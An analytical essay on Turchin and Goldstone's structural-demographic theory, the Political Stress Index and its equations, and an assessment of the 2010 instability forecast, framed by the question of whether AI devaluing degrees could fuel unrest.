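# Elite Overproduction as a Forecast of Political Unrest When AI Devalues Degrees

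## What does the theory of elite overproduction claim?

Elite overproduction occurs when a society has more people holding or seeking elite positions than it has positions to give them. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, calls it inherently destabilising. The idea is part of structural-demographic theory, which traces revolutions, civil wars and waves of rioting to pressures that build up over decades in the general population, among the elites and within the state. Peter Turchin, an ecologist by training, and the sociologist Jack Goldstone are its main developers. They define elites as the small part of a population that holds most of the coercive, economic, administrative and ideological power. Few graduates belong to that group, but many hope to join it or at least come near it. The theory counts them as elite aspirants, who seek an elite position,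 often through an advanced degree, and may not get one.

For decades, law firms, banks, software companies and government departments have hired people with degrees to do work that AI systems increasingly do. If AI takes over much of that work, will frustrated graduates destabilise politics, and can anyone predict it? The answer depends on whether degrees are losing value, whether such a loss causes unrest, and whether the theory can predict unrest. These questions are separate because graduates could stay quiet even if their degrees lost much of their value, or could revolt without any warning sign in the indicators.

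### Origins

In the nineteenth century, Alexis de Tocqueville described the problem in *Democracy in America* as a shortage of government jobs. An American with some education and money went into business or bought land, he observed, while a European in the same position looked for a government post. The number of posts is limited, but the number of people who want one keeps growing as social conditions become more equal. A government in that position faces "a permanent opposition", and Tocqueville feared that the disappointed would one day overturn the constitution to open up posts for themselves. His argument assumes that public employment is the only outlet for ambition, so a surplus of office-seekers need not form where business offers another way up.

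Tocqueville later argued that rising expectations can lead to revolt. France was growing richer before 1789, and the districts that had improved most became the main centres of revolution. He reasoned that people put up with hardships that seem inevitable, but not once they see a way out. Twentieth-century scholars connected this to schooling. In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, the economists Campante and Chor summarise James Davies's 1962 argument that the expansion of education raises expectations which, if unmet, can spill over into political violence.

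In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington applied the argument to graduates in particular. He held that modern societies are stable but that modernizing makes societies unstable. Cities, schools and mass media raise people's aspirations, and disappointment turns into disorder where political institutions are too weak to handle the newcomers. The kind of disorder depends on education. "Alienated university graduates prepare revolutions," he wrote, whereas alienated leavers of secondary and technical schools plan coups, and those who leave after primary school cause more frequent but less significant trouble. One of his examples was South Korea, where by one estimate Seoul's law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the field could absorb, and students were the principal source of instability in the years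 that followed.

Huntington blamed universities for teaching skills their countries did not need, which left a surplus of graduates alongside a shortage of skilled labour. The claim about alienation does not depend on that cause, because a lawyer whose field shrinks after graduation is in much the same position as one whose field was never large enough.

In *Demographic Structural Theory*, a memoir of the theory's origins, Goldstone (2017) recalls being struck as a graduate student by how many conflicts a revolution contains. Strikes, coups and peasant rebellions each set one group against another, but in a revolution elites fight the state and each other while peasants fight landlords and workers fight employers. Any explanation therefore had to cover a vulnerable state, divided elites and popular grievances at once. Goldstone also disagreed with Theda Skocpol, then writing one of the best-known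 books on revolutions, who thought that peasants and workers always had enough grievances to revolt and were only waiting for a crisis at the top. Goldstone believed that popular grievances rose and fell with wages and access to land, so they needed explaining too.

Historians had already noticed that revolutions cluster, in the mid-seventeenth century from England to China and again in the decades around 1800, which would be unlikely if these conditions varied independently. While helping to teach a course on the American baby boom, Goldstone came to suspect that population growth was the common cause. In an agrarian economy, a growing population needs larger armies, which strain the treasury. Workers move to the towns and push wages down, while rents rise. Higher rents and bigger towns enrich some families enough for them to seek elite positions, but a government short of money cannot create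 positions at the same rate. Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) applied this reasoning to England, France, the Ottoman Empire and China, using a numerical measure of the combined strain, the Political Stress Index (PSI).

Turchin made the theory into a dynamic model, in which the parts of a society change over time in response to one another. Real wages in the model depend on GDP per person, on the balance between the demand for labour and its supply, and on non-market forces such as power relations and social norms. When there are more workers than jobs, wages fall behind economic growth and employers keep the difference. Cheap labour then helps more people to grow rich and seek elite status, until they outnumber the elite positions available. Population growth, the original driver, is now one of several possible causes of an oversupply of labour. This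 lets Turchin apply the theory to rich industrial countries, as in the 2010 forecast that unrest would rise in the United States and western Europe. A fall in the demand for labour also has the same effect in the model as a rise in supply.

### The three pressures

Popular immiseration, the pressure that comes from the general population, is a decline in ordinary people's living standards or in their share of economic growth. Goldstone tracked it with real wages and rents. Turchin introduced the relative wage, the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person, which *A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023) counts among his major innovations. Real and relative wages can move in opposite directions. If a typical wage rises from 40,000 to 44,000 dollars after inflation while GDP per person rises from 50,000 to 75,000, workers can buy more, but the relative wage drops from 0.80 to 0.59.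 Turchin uses the typical wage rather than labour's total share of national income because the total includes the salaries of elites such as chief executives and corporate lawyers. Discontent is easier to mobilise when a large share of people are in their twenties, an age group Turchin considers especially open to radical ideas, and when a large share live in cities, where they can act together.

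Elite overproduction is the pressure towards unrest that comes from the upper part of society. Turchin divides this part into established elites, who inherited their position; new elites, who earned it; and aspirants, who include people with recent wealth or educational credentials and children of elite families at risk of losing their place. As their numbers grow, average elite income falls and competition increases. Rivals spend more on display, which raises the income anyone needs to keep up, and the norms that restrain political conflict weaken. Some aspirants who fail become counter-elites, people with elite skills or connections who organise against the existing order. The mechanism can work even if most do not, because a movement needs a limited number of organisers, lawyers and writers. The theory does not specify how many disappointed aspirants it takes to produce them.

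The state adds to the pressure when its debts grow and when the population and the elites lose trust in its institutions. *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown* (Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, 2017) explains that a fiscal crisis can lead to violence because it weakens the government's control over the police and the army.

In the theory, all three conditions matter because each is usually manageable without the others. Poor and angry people without allies among the elites can riot, but a solvent state with loyal forces can usually contain them. If elites quarrel while most people are content, they have few followers, and their struggle is likely to stay at court or in parliament. A government that has run out of money can raise taxes or reform if the elites are united behind it. Turchin multiplies the three terms in the PSI, so a very low value for one holds down the whole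 index.

Turchin's popular book *End Times* (2023) illustrates the role of elites with the massive protests in Russia in 2011, Ukraine in 2014 and Belarus in 2020. As Goldstone retells it, the military and the administration stayed loyal in Russia and Belarus, and the protests petered out within a year. In Ukraine these groups split, wealthy businessmen and leaders in parliament joined the opposition, the president fled, and the government fell.

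In this theory, a surplus of degree-holders caused by AI is not enough on its own to bring on a crisis. A country could remain calm even with a whole generation of disappointed graduates if ordinary wages kept pace with growth and the state stayed solvent and trusted. But the theory also gives reason to doubt that a graduate surplus, lagging wages and a weak state would stay separate for long. Many aspirants want government positions, for example, and a government in financial trouble has fewer to offer.

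### Slow pressures and sudden triggers

Structural-demographic theory does not try to predict the day a revolution starts. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes in his 1991 book, and Turchin has often repeated the comparison. Strain builds up along a fault over a long time, and then a sudden slip releases it. In politics, the strain is the three pressures, which Turchin calls structural conditions. The slip is a trigger, an event that immediately precedes the outbreak. The trigger for the Arab Spring came in Tunisia at the end of 2010, when a fruit vendor set himself on fire.

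Structural variables such as wages, elite numbers and public debt change over years and decades, while a riot can build up in hours. Turchin and colleagues describe the result of long-term structural pressure as a "revolutionary situation", in which radical movements grow easily and violence becomes more likely. Something outside the structural variables still has to turn that situation into a revolution. Writing about the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020, Turchin pointed out that the police kill hundreds of Americans every year. Very few of those deaths lead to nationwide protest, so the nature of the event cannot by itself explain the scale of the response.

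The theory can therefore forecast, at most, a period of raised risk. It might identify a country as unusually prone to unrest in the coming decade, much as a geologist can identify a dangerous fault without predicting the date of the next earthquake. Turchin also maintains that built-up pressures themselves cause many of the triggers. If so, it matters less that no single trigger can be predicted, because under high pressure another will soon occur. Turchin and colleagues think that predicting whether protests will spread or die down once they begin requires separate models of how groups and individuals behave.

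The distinction between pressure and triggers makes the theory harder to refute. If a country with high measured pressure stays calm, a defender of the theory can always reply that no trigger has come yet. Such a forecast can be refuted only if the forecaster states beforehand which period it covers, which kinds of event count, and how many of them would be more than usual.

### What a degree is worth

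In the theory, a degree is a route to elite status. The argument about AI therefore depends on credential value, which is what a degree adds to its holder's pay, access to jobs and social standing. These three can change separately.

One part is skill. Employers pay engineering graduates to do things that other people cannot. Campante and Chor add that the skills people gain through education are useful in politics as well as in production. For example, a trained lawyer who finds no legal work can still draft, argue and organise.

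A degree is also a signal to employers. They cannot see how able or diligent an applicant is before hiring, so they may take a degree as evidence of both, reasoning that able and diligent people find it easier to earn one. This signal can raise a graduate's pay even if the course taught nothing useful for the job, but it weakens if employers come to believe that almost anyone can get the degree.

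The remaining part is rank, the place that a degree gives its holder relative to everyone else. Rank falls when more people hold the same degree, even if each of them has learned as much as earlier graduates did. For example, a town might have 100 young people and 100 jobs, ten of which are elite positions. Employers always prefer graduates and choose among them at random. If ten of the young people have degrees, all ten get elite positions. If 40 have degrees, each has a one-in-four chance of getting an elite position. Tocqueville wrote that when candidates look nearly alike, everyone has to pass through the same series of petty preliminary tests, and advancement slows for all. A present-day equivalent would be the second degree or unpaid internship that applicants add to stand out.

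The same example shows why this loss can be hard to see in pay data. With ten graduates, the average graduate holds the job ranked 5.5 and the average non-graduate the job ranked 55.5. With 40 graduates, the averages are 20.5 and 70.5. Both groups have moved down 15 places, so the gap between them is still 50. If pay fell by the same amount with each step down the ranking, the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates would not change, even though three-quarters of the graduates had missed the positions they studied for. The college wage premium, which measures how much more graduates earn than people without a degree, can therefore hold steady while the number of elite aspirants grows. Each young person still has good reason to get a degree, because the jobs held by people without one have become worse too.

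AI could also create a surplus by removing elite jobs. If the town still has ten graduates but AI does the work of six of its ten elite jobs, six graduates miss out. Their skills may also lose value if a machine can do the same tasks at lower cost. This surplus could form faster, because universities add graduates one cohort at a time, over decades, whereas employers could cut jobs within a few years. Turchin's case for forecasting rests on pressures that build slowly and predictably, and a surplus that formed this quickly would leave much less time to see it coming.

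## How does the Political Stress Index combine wages, elites and the state?

The PSI is a product of three terms, one for each of the pressures in the theory. Goldstone built the original for a doctoral thesis on the English Revolution of 1640, from numerical stand-ins for popular mobilisation, elite competition and the crown's money troubles. By Goldstone's account it was low and stable before the seventeenth century, climbed to a peak between 1640 and 1660, and then came down. In the 2013 paper *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, Turchin kept the logic but changed the formulas. This is the version behind the modern American index, and other researchers have since applied it to Britain and Poland:

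PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP stands for mass mobilisation potential, EMP for elite mobilisation potential and SFD for state fiscal distress. Each is a product in its own right:

MMP = (1/w) × u × A

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (Y/G) × D

| Symbol | Meaning | Modern US version |
|---|---|---|
| w | relative wage: typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person | measured |
| u | share of the population living in cities | measured |
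| A | share of the population aged 20 to 29 | measured |
| ε | relative elite income: average elite income divided by GDP per person | calculated |
| E/N, or e | elite numbers as a share of the population N | calculated |
| s | government employees per head of population | treated as constant |
| Y/G | national debt divided by GDP | measured |
| D | share of the public that distrusts the government | measured |

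### The reasoning behind each term

The first term uses the inverse of the relative wage, 1/w, so the index rises when the relative wage falls. If w drops from 0.8 to 0.6, 1/w goes from 1.25 to 1.67, and the whole index rises by a third. The urban share and the share of people in their twenties are proxies for how easily people can be mobilised, but they also reflect the labour market. Surplus rural workers move to the cities, and an unusually large generation pushes down its own wages when it enters the workforce. A baby boom can therefore raise MMP directly, through A, and indirectly, through w.

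*Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo et al., 2017) uses the same formula but replaces the typical wage with average earnings. A boom in top salaries could therefore hide some of the immiseration that the wage term should capture.

EMP has an economic part and a political part. The economic part, 1/ε, rises when average elite income falls relative to GDP per person, either because elites have less income to share or because more people are sharing it. The political part, E/(sN), divides the number of elites by the number of government employees, so a clerk's job counts as much as a judge's. Turchin leaves the share of young people out of EMP because MMP already includes it.

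The state term, SFD, multiplies debt by distrust. In a draft of *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History*, Turchin (2013) considered a more direct measure of distress, the share of government revenue spent on servicing debt. But this share depends on interest rates, which can jump as soon as investors begin to doubt that a government will pay. Turchin judged investors' confidence too volatile to predict and used the public's trust in government institutions instead. As a result, SFD can rise for a country that still borrows cheaply. Turchin noted that the United States was then in that position, with a fast-growing debt and a very low cost of servicing it.

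### Elite numbers and elite income

The American index has no direct count of elites, so Turchin calculates their number from wages. Elite numbers change through births and deaths, and through people moving in and out of the elite. Suppose elites and everyone else multiply at the same rate r. Then E grows by rE + μN a year, where μ is net upward mobility: the people who enter the elite in a year, minus those who drop out, as a share of the population. Dividing by N cancels the births and deaths, and e changes by exactly μ. Turchin then assumes that mobility depends on the relative wage:

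de/dt = μ0 (w0 − w)/w

This equation expresses mathematically how low relative wages let more people move into the elite. The constant w0 is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, so the elite grows when the relative wage is below w0 and shrinks when it is above. The constant μ0 sets how strongly mobility responds to the relative wage.

With the values Turchin uses for the modern United States, μ0 = 0.1 and w0 = 1, a relative wage of 0.8 adds 0.025 to e every year. If e starts at 1, ten such years raise it to 1.25. A relative wage of 1.2 subtracts only 0.017 a year, so ten years of wages 20 per cent below w0 followed by ten years 20 per cent above it leave more elites than there were at the start. The equation also sets no limits on e. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, point out that a long enough run of low or high wages can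 push the elite share above 100 per cent or below zero, and propose an extra factor that slows the change in e as it nears either limit.

Elite income comes from what remains after workers have had their wages. If L workers each earn W, the surplus is G − WL. Sharing it among E elites gives their average income, and dividing that by GDP per person gives

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ is the share of the population that works, about one half. If w is 1, workers receive half of GDP. An elite of 2 per cent of the population then has an average income 25 times GDP per person, and an elite of 4 per cent has 12.5 times. Because a few people at the top receive a very large share of elite income, Turchin does not read ε as what a typical elite household earns. It serves as an inverse measure of competition, so a low ε means many people fighting over a limited surplus.

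The formula assumes that the state takes no share of output. Turchin considers this reasonable for nineteenth-century America, where the government took a few per cent of GDP, and says the twentieth century needs a more elaborate version. Yet *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) gives the simple formula as the one used for the modern forecast.

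Since e accumulates year by year, elite numbers respond to wages with a delay. Turchin ran a model of four north-eastern states before the Civil War, with elites starting at 1 per cent of the urban population. In the model, relative wages rise until about 1820, then fall as migrants from a crowded countryside fill the cities. Elite numbers barely move until 1840, reach 2 per cent by 1860 and keep climbing. The index is lowest around 1830 and rises sharply in the 1850s. In the modern American run, elite numbers turn up around 1980, also about twenty years after the relative wage turns down.

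### What more elites and less trust do to the index

Putting the formula for ε into the elite term gives

EMP = e² / (s(1 − λw))

The elite term (EMP) grows with the square of the number of elites. If that number doubles, each elite earns half as much and faces twice as many rivals for each government post, so EMP quadruples. If the number of elites grows by 20 per cent while everything else stays the same, the index rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

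If the share of people who trust the government falls from 40 to 20 per cent, distrust rises from 60 to 80 per cent, which multiplies the index by 80/60, or 1.33. This halving of trust raises the index less than a one-fifth increase in elite numbers does, and the two changes together multiply it by 1.92. Distrust cannot exceed 100 per cent, so from a starting point of 60 per cent it can never multiply the index by more than 1.67. The urban share has a similar ceiling, but the equation sets no limit on elite numbers, which can come to dominate the result over a long period.

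Stachowiak and Pasek object that this counts elites twice. Turchin would answer that competition for money and competition for office differ, and that both get worse as elites grow more numerous. But in the modern American calculation, both parts come from the same simulated elite numbers, e, so neither adds independent information and any error in e enters the index twice. Turchin avoided this with the share of young people. The problem is smaller where researchers can measure elite incomes instead of deducing them from elite numbers.

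A fall in wages (w) raises 1/w in the population term, but it also leaves a larger surplus for the elites, which eases competition among them. Suppose w drops from 1 to 0.8, with λ at 0.5. MMP rises by a factor of 1.25, while EMP falls to 0.83 of its old value, so the index rises by only 4 per cent at first. After ten years at the lower wage, e has grown by a quarter and the index is about 63 per cent above where it began. In these equations, low wages raise the index mainly by gradually enlarging the elite.

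The PSI has no natural unit, and its absolute value depends on arbitrary choices such as whether debt is a percentage or a fraction. Turchin drops constant factors for the same reason. A reading of 30 for one country and 15 for another does not mean that the first is in twice as much danger. Only changes over time within one country are informative, and even then a forecaster can tell that pressure is rising but not the level at which unrest will begin.

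### Measured and simulated inputs

Most of the American inputs are published statistics. Wages and GDP come from MeasuringWorth, an economic-history database. Median wage data exist only for recent decades, so Turchin uses production workers' pay. The urban share comes from *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the age structure from the Census Bureau and the debt from the Treasury. Turchin measures distrust by the proportion of people who tell the Pew Research Center they trust the government in Washington only "some of the time" or "never". The Pew series and the modern index both start in 1958.

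The relative wage is measured, but Turchin also fitted the theory's model of real wages to data from 1927 to 2012, using the real minimum wage as a proxy for non-market forces. GDP per person alone accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in real wages. Adding the ratio of labour demand to labour supply raises this to 93 per cent, and adding the minimum wage raises it to 98 per cent. Series that mostly rise together fit one another easily, so these percentages overstate how well the model explains wages. Turchin also chose the five-year delay in the wage response to match the point at which American wages stopped growing. The fitted curve's match with the smaller ups and downs after that point is better evidence, because Turchin had not expected it.

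The estimates imply that a 10 per cent fall in the ratio of labour demand to labour supply lowers real wages by about 16 per cent five years later. They also imply that 1 per cent growth in GDP per person raises wages by only 0.6 per cent if nothing else changes, so growth by itself lowers the relative wage. Turchin estimates labour demand by dividing GDP by output per hour, so a technology that raises output per hour faster than GDP lowers estimated demand.

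Elite numbers and elite income, however, are both simulated in the American index. Turchin feeds the wage series into the two equations, so the shape of the e curve follows from the shape of the w curve. Everything the index contains about elites is therefore derived from data on workers' pay. The post-1980 surge in elite competition, the most distinctive part of the modern result, is inferred from the theory, so it cannot serve as evidence for it.

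Turchin checked the simulated rise, roughly threefold since 1980, against other evidence. Between 1983 and 2007 the share of households worth more than 1 million dollars (in 1995 prices) grew from 2.9 to 6.3 per cent, and the share worth more than 5 million grew from 0.29 to 1.26 per cent. The predicted tripling lies between these two increases. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to cross as a country gets richer, so some of the new millionaires reflect general growth in wealth rather than a change in rank. Turchin also reports that between 2000 and 2010 the number of candidates rose by 54 per cent for the House of Representatives and by 61 per cent for the Senate. By 2012 both numbers had fallen, to 39 and 31 per cent above the 2000 level. These figures support the direction of the simulated rise but do not establish its size.

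The size of the rise in e matters because e is squared, and it depends on μ0 and w0. Turchin says that any reasonable values give the same pattern, and that w0 moves the turning point by a few years while μ0 sets only the height of the rise. Turchin and Korotayev describe the parameters as estimated from the data. Stachowiak and Pasek find little justification for them, and note that Turchin set μ0 at 0.002 for the period before the Civil War and at 0.1 for the modern one. Different units may explain part of that gap. The modern run expresses e relative to its pre-war average, while the earlier one starts from elites as a small percentage of the urban population. A rise of 0.002 on a base of 0.02 is proportionally the same as a rise of 0.1 on a base of 1.

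The choice of w0 can still change the index considerably. If the relative wage stays at 0.9 for thirty years and e starts at 1, setting w0 to 1 brings e to 1.33 and raises the elite term by a factor of 1.78. Setting w0 to 1.05 brings e to 1.5 and raises the term by a factor of 2.25. A 5 per cent increase in w0, which nobody can observe, therefore raises the final index by more than a quarter. Stachowiak and Pasek found the same sensitivity when they ran the equations on Polish data.

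The measured series also have gaps. Turchin (2025), in *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, reports that the 2016 book *Ages of Discord* drew on about forty indicators, but the American database stopped at 2015. An update was under way in October 2025. Annual statistics on wages and debt are suitable for tracking pressures that build over decades, but following a rapid change in the labour market would require more up-to-date data.

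### The choice to multiply

The index multiplies its three terms, so a term near zero cancels the others and a high reading requires all three pressures. If the terms were added, extreme poverty alone could produce a high reading. Multiplication also makes proportional changes count equally, so doubling the state term has the same effect as doubling the population term, whatever their units.

An economist might prefer to raise each term to its own power, which would give some pressures more weight than others. In the draft book, Turchin agrees that this would be better in principle but sees no theoretical or empirical basis for choosing the powers, so the index uses the plain product, which weights all three terms equally. Turchin adds that the choice makes little difference to the overall pattern because the three terms tend to rise and fall together. This is a fair defence of the curve's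 shape, but it also means that when all three rise at once in a country, researchers cannot tell which of them matters or whether the product predicts unrest any better than one term alone would.

Turchin's Civil War model uses only two of the index's three pressures. The United States had no fiscal crisis in the 1850s, and Turchin held the state term constant on the grounds that the state played a minor role. This may be a sensible adjustment to the case, but if the modeller can set aside a term that did not change, the claim that all three pressures are necessary becomes hard to test.

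Errors also compound, so if each of the three terms is 10 per cent too high, the index is 33 per cent too high. Independent errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a mistaken constant in the elite equation pushes e the same way every year, so its effect grows with the length of the run.

### What the index leaves out

No variable in the PSI measures how many people have degrees or how many graduate jobs exist. In the elite equation, elite numbers can rise faster than the population only when low wages for ordinary workers increase upward mobility. If universities doubled their intake or law firms stopped hiring, e would not change unless the relative wage did. The number of government posts per head could in principle capture part of a shortage of positions. It varied in the Civil War model, as the federal government grew from about 0.5 to more than 1 employee per thousand people.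 Turchin treats it as constant in the modern American version, so that index reflects growth in the number of elite aspirants but not a shortage of positions for them.

Ideology is missing too, apart from the question about trust. Turchin believes social mood and cultural attitudes play a key role in ending periods of conflict, but finds them hard to quantify. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest adding a measure of polarisation, since conflicts over abortion or race need not follow wages or debt. They also note that discontented people can leave. Poland had a large generation in its twenties around 2006, soon after it joined the European Union, and many of them emigrated.

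The index accounts for repression only indirectly, through the state's finances. Two countries with the same levels of debt and distrust get the same state term, even if one has a free press and the other a large secret police. Polls are also a poor measure of distrust where people cannot safely say what they think.

The PSI deliberately excludes foreign influences, and Turchin and Korotayev give as examples a neighbour that foments insurrection, a jump in world food prices and a successful revolution in a culturally similar country. They also leave out a shorter cycle of American violence, which peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and was due to peak again around 2020. They do so partly to keep the model simple and partly because the 2010 forecast did not include the cycle.

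## Did the forecast made in 2010 come true?

In February 2010 *Nature* published a short letter by Turchin headed "Political instability may be a contributor in the coming decade". In one sentence, Turchin called it "likely" that western Europe and the United States would become less stable over the following ten years. The letter gives no more exact probability, and it does not define instability or how much it would have to grow for the forecast to count as correct.

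The forecast rested mainly on the rising PSI. Turchin (2020) writes in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that the American work began because people at talks about historical societies kept asking where their own society stood. Turchin started collecting data in 2006 or 2007, had a working model by early 2010, and found the results frightening. The letter had no room for the model, so the details appeared only in the 2013 paper. The curve that Turchin and Korotayev later presented uses data up to 2011 and projects the index from 2012 to 2020, so outsiders cannot check what the model showed in February 2010. It probably showed much the same as the later curve, because, as Turchin told VICE, the underlying trends had been worsening since about 1980.

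Many readers noticed the separate 50-year cycle of violence more than the index. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, a commentary on the letter, describes it as arguing that America and Europe are in a predictable 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev later stated that the forecast did not include the cycle, which is hard to reconcile with this description.

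The index and the cycle also imply different dates. A rising index implies that things will get gradually worse over a decade, while the cycle, which last peaked around 1970, implies a burst of unrest around 2020. Later accounts vary between these two readings. Turchin and Korotayev tested the decade from 2010 to 2020. *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem* (Chan, 2020), published in *Time* magazine, described a prediction of major upheaval beginning around 2020. In a January 2017 blog post, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, Turchin wrote that the 2010 prediction concerned the 2020s. Between them, these versions would let unrest at almost any time from 2010 to 2030 count as confirmation.

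### A database of deadly unrest

The evidence for the cycle comes from a database that Turchin described in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012), two years after the letter. It holds 1,590 events that each killed at least one person, sorted by who attacked whom. In a riot, groups of about a dozen people or more clash with each other, and in a lynching, a group kills one person or a few. Terrorism covers attacks by one or a few people on many, including shooting rampages at schools and workplaces, and Turchin grouped assassinations with it. The database leaves out gang killings, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Revolution and the Civil War, whose 620,000 battle deaths would far outnumber all the other deaths combined.

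There were 35 events every five years on average, but they were spread very unevenly. The first quarter of the nineteenth century was peaceful. Violence rose in the 1830s, peaked in the 1860s and stayed high until about 1920. It then fell until the 1950s and began rising again after 1960. Turchin applied spectral analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths, and found one wave of roughly 150 years and another of about 50. The shorter wave accounts for the peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

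Turchin explains the 50-year wave as a swing in mood between generations. People who have lived through serious violence will accept almost anything to avoid more of it, and they keep the country calm while they are in charge. After twenty or thirty years they retire or die, and a generation that never saw the violence replaces them. If the underlying pressures persist, conflict returns about two generations after the last outbreak.

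Three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle. If the pattern held, there should also have been a peak around 1820, but the record shows none. Turchin and Korotayev think that favourable conditions suppressed it. The 50-year wave does not appear in Chinese history. In the 2012 paper, Turchin called the extension to 2020 "a simple projection, rather than a scientific prediction", because it included no account of causes. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, thought the evidence justified a mild increase in expectations of instability around 2020.

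Turchin also checked how complete the record is by comparing its main source, the historian Paul Gilje's collection of American riots, with a search of the *Hartford Courant*, a newspaper Gilje had not used. Gilje's collection had 538 riots that met the definition and the newspaper search found 307, but only 115 appeared in both. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches gives 538 × 307 / 115, or about 1,436 riots in all. The two sources together had recorded about half of these.

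The two series still rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.82, so the timing of the peaks is probably sound. The levels are much less reliable. Newspapers reported more events over time, and Turchin's database has only 451 victims of lynching between 1882 and 1964, while *Historical Statistics of the United States* gives at least 4,745 for the same period. Turchin concluded that nobody should use the database to compare distant eras.

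### The assessment of 2020

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast against another source, the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which covers more than 200 countries. They used two of the eight kinds of domestic conflict it counts, anti-government demonstrations and riots. An anti-government demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people whose main purpose is to oppose government policy or authority. A riot is a violent demonstration or clash of more than 100 people that involves physical force. They left out other kinds, such as purges and revolutions, as too rare in mature democracies to show a trend.

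In the United States, both measures jumped in the late 1960s, fell back and stayed low until 2010, then rose about tenfold. Riots dominated the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations outnumbered them five to one. Britain's earlier peak came in the early 1980s, when riots were about twice as frequent as demonstrations. Both measures also rose sharply there after 2010, but demonstrations were far more common than riots. France, Italy and Spain had earlier peaks at different times, but their trends after 2010 were similar to those in the United States and Britain. The study excluded Germany because its reunification in 1990 complicates the comparison. It concluded that the theory's models had accurately predicted what happened in the United States and Britain.

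This is generous for Britain, because Ortmans and colleagues published the British model in 2017, when most of the decade was over. The rest of western Europe had no model, only the sentence in *Nature*.

The direction of the forecast was right, and a tenfold increase is too large to explain by chance variation from year to year. Turchin and Korotayev's best argument is that the forecast went against the trend. Violent unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years by 2010, and extending that trend would have meant forecasting less unrest. In 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argued that violence had declined in both the long and the short run.

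The argument works for riots and demonstrations, but less well for deadly violence. In his 2012 paper, Turchin described a general upward trend since the 1950s, which in the three decades before the paper came mostly from terrorism, especially shooting rampages. Turchin and Korotayev also write that peaceful spells of one or two generations are common in history and that violence has followed them in every case studied in detail. Someone who knew only this and saw that the counts were already close to zero could have forecast a rise without any index.

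### Reasons to doubt the score

In 2012 Turchin excluded peaceful demonstrations and non-violent strikes from the violence database because he considered them a normal part of democracy and therefore not political instability. Yet in the 2020 assessment they make up about five-sixths of the events that confirm the forecast for the United States. Riots also rose about tenfold, so the result does not depend on demonstrations alone. But a decade of mostly peaceful protest is milder than the theory's language of breakdown and revolution suggests.

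Turchin, who made the forecast, also helped choose the measures used to test it, and did so at the end of the decade, when protest had visibly grown. He and Korotayev give a sensible reason for their choice, and in a June 2020 blog post Turchin added that almost all the indicators they had examined rose after 2010. This reassurance would have been unnecessary if the 2010 letter had named the archive and the measures.

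The counts depend on what newspapers print, and the authors acknowledge that the archive has biases. They checked its counts of American riots against the violence database, and the two agree on the peak of the late 1960s and the decline that followed. But the comparison ends in 2010, so it doesn't cover the decade of the forecast. If reporters grew more interested in protest after 2010, or learned of small protests more easily through social media, the count would rise even if the number of protests did not.

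A count of events also ignores their size, so a march of 150 people counts the same as a march of half a million. When Turchin posted the curves in June 2020, a reader asked why the line stayed flat around 2003, when huge crowds were marching against the Iraq war. Turchin replied with only the name of the data source.

Protest grew in five countries at about the same time, which the theory does not easily explain. Turchin and Korotayev want a separate model for each country because the pressures build up at different speeds in different places. A simultaneous jump suggests a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, the spread of smartphones or the example of the Arab Spring, and the PSI deliberately excludes influences from abroad. In that case the forecast would have been correct, but not for the reasons the theory gives. A defender could answer that shared shocks are triggers, and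 that these countries responded so strongly because pressure was high. To test that, researchers would have to compare these countries with ones where the index was low, and the assessment includes none.

Turchin and Korotayev accept that countries in a closely connected world are not independent cases. Forecasts of pressures that build over decades must cover at least ten years, so such tests will always be few, and Turchin and Korotayev regard past crises, rather than this one forecast, as the main evidence for the theory.

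In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objects to how Turchin defines instability. Turchin identifies two great eras of instability in the United States, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present. Mounk finds these boundaries arbitrary and asks whether the 1980s were really more unstable than the 1960s. Turchin can reply that the turmoil of the late 1960s belongs to the 50-year cycle, which runs on top of the longer wave. That reply is consistent with his theory, but having two overlapping cycles makes it easier to explain away a decade that doesn't fit. Mounk also doubts that the frequency of riots and lynchings is an adequate measure of instability. A disputed election or a constitutional crisis would not appear in the violence database unless someone died.

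Mounk's other objection is to Turchin's Civil War model. He points out that in Turchin's own data, riots and similar events in the four north-eastern states the model covers peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then fell rapidly, so unrest was greatest when the index was lowest. The national figures fit the model better, since deaths per head from political violence rose more than a hundredfold between 1820 and 1860. But some of the worst of that violence took place in Kansas and other places far from the four states the model was meant to explain.

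### After 2020

Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's death. In June, as those protests spread, Turchin declared the forecast correct and added that the protests could subside the next day or escalate. In a postscript to the analysis, Turchin and Korotayev expected heightened instability to last for years, because past periods of it typically lasted 10 to 15 years. Before the presidential election that autumn, Goldstone and Turchin wrote, in an article quoted by BuzzFeed News, that almost any outcome was likely to bring protests on a scale not seen this century. A mob stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but no protest after the election came close in size to the marches of summer 2020.

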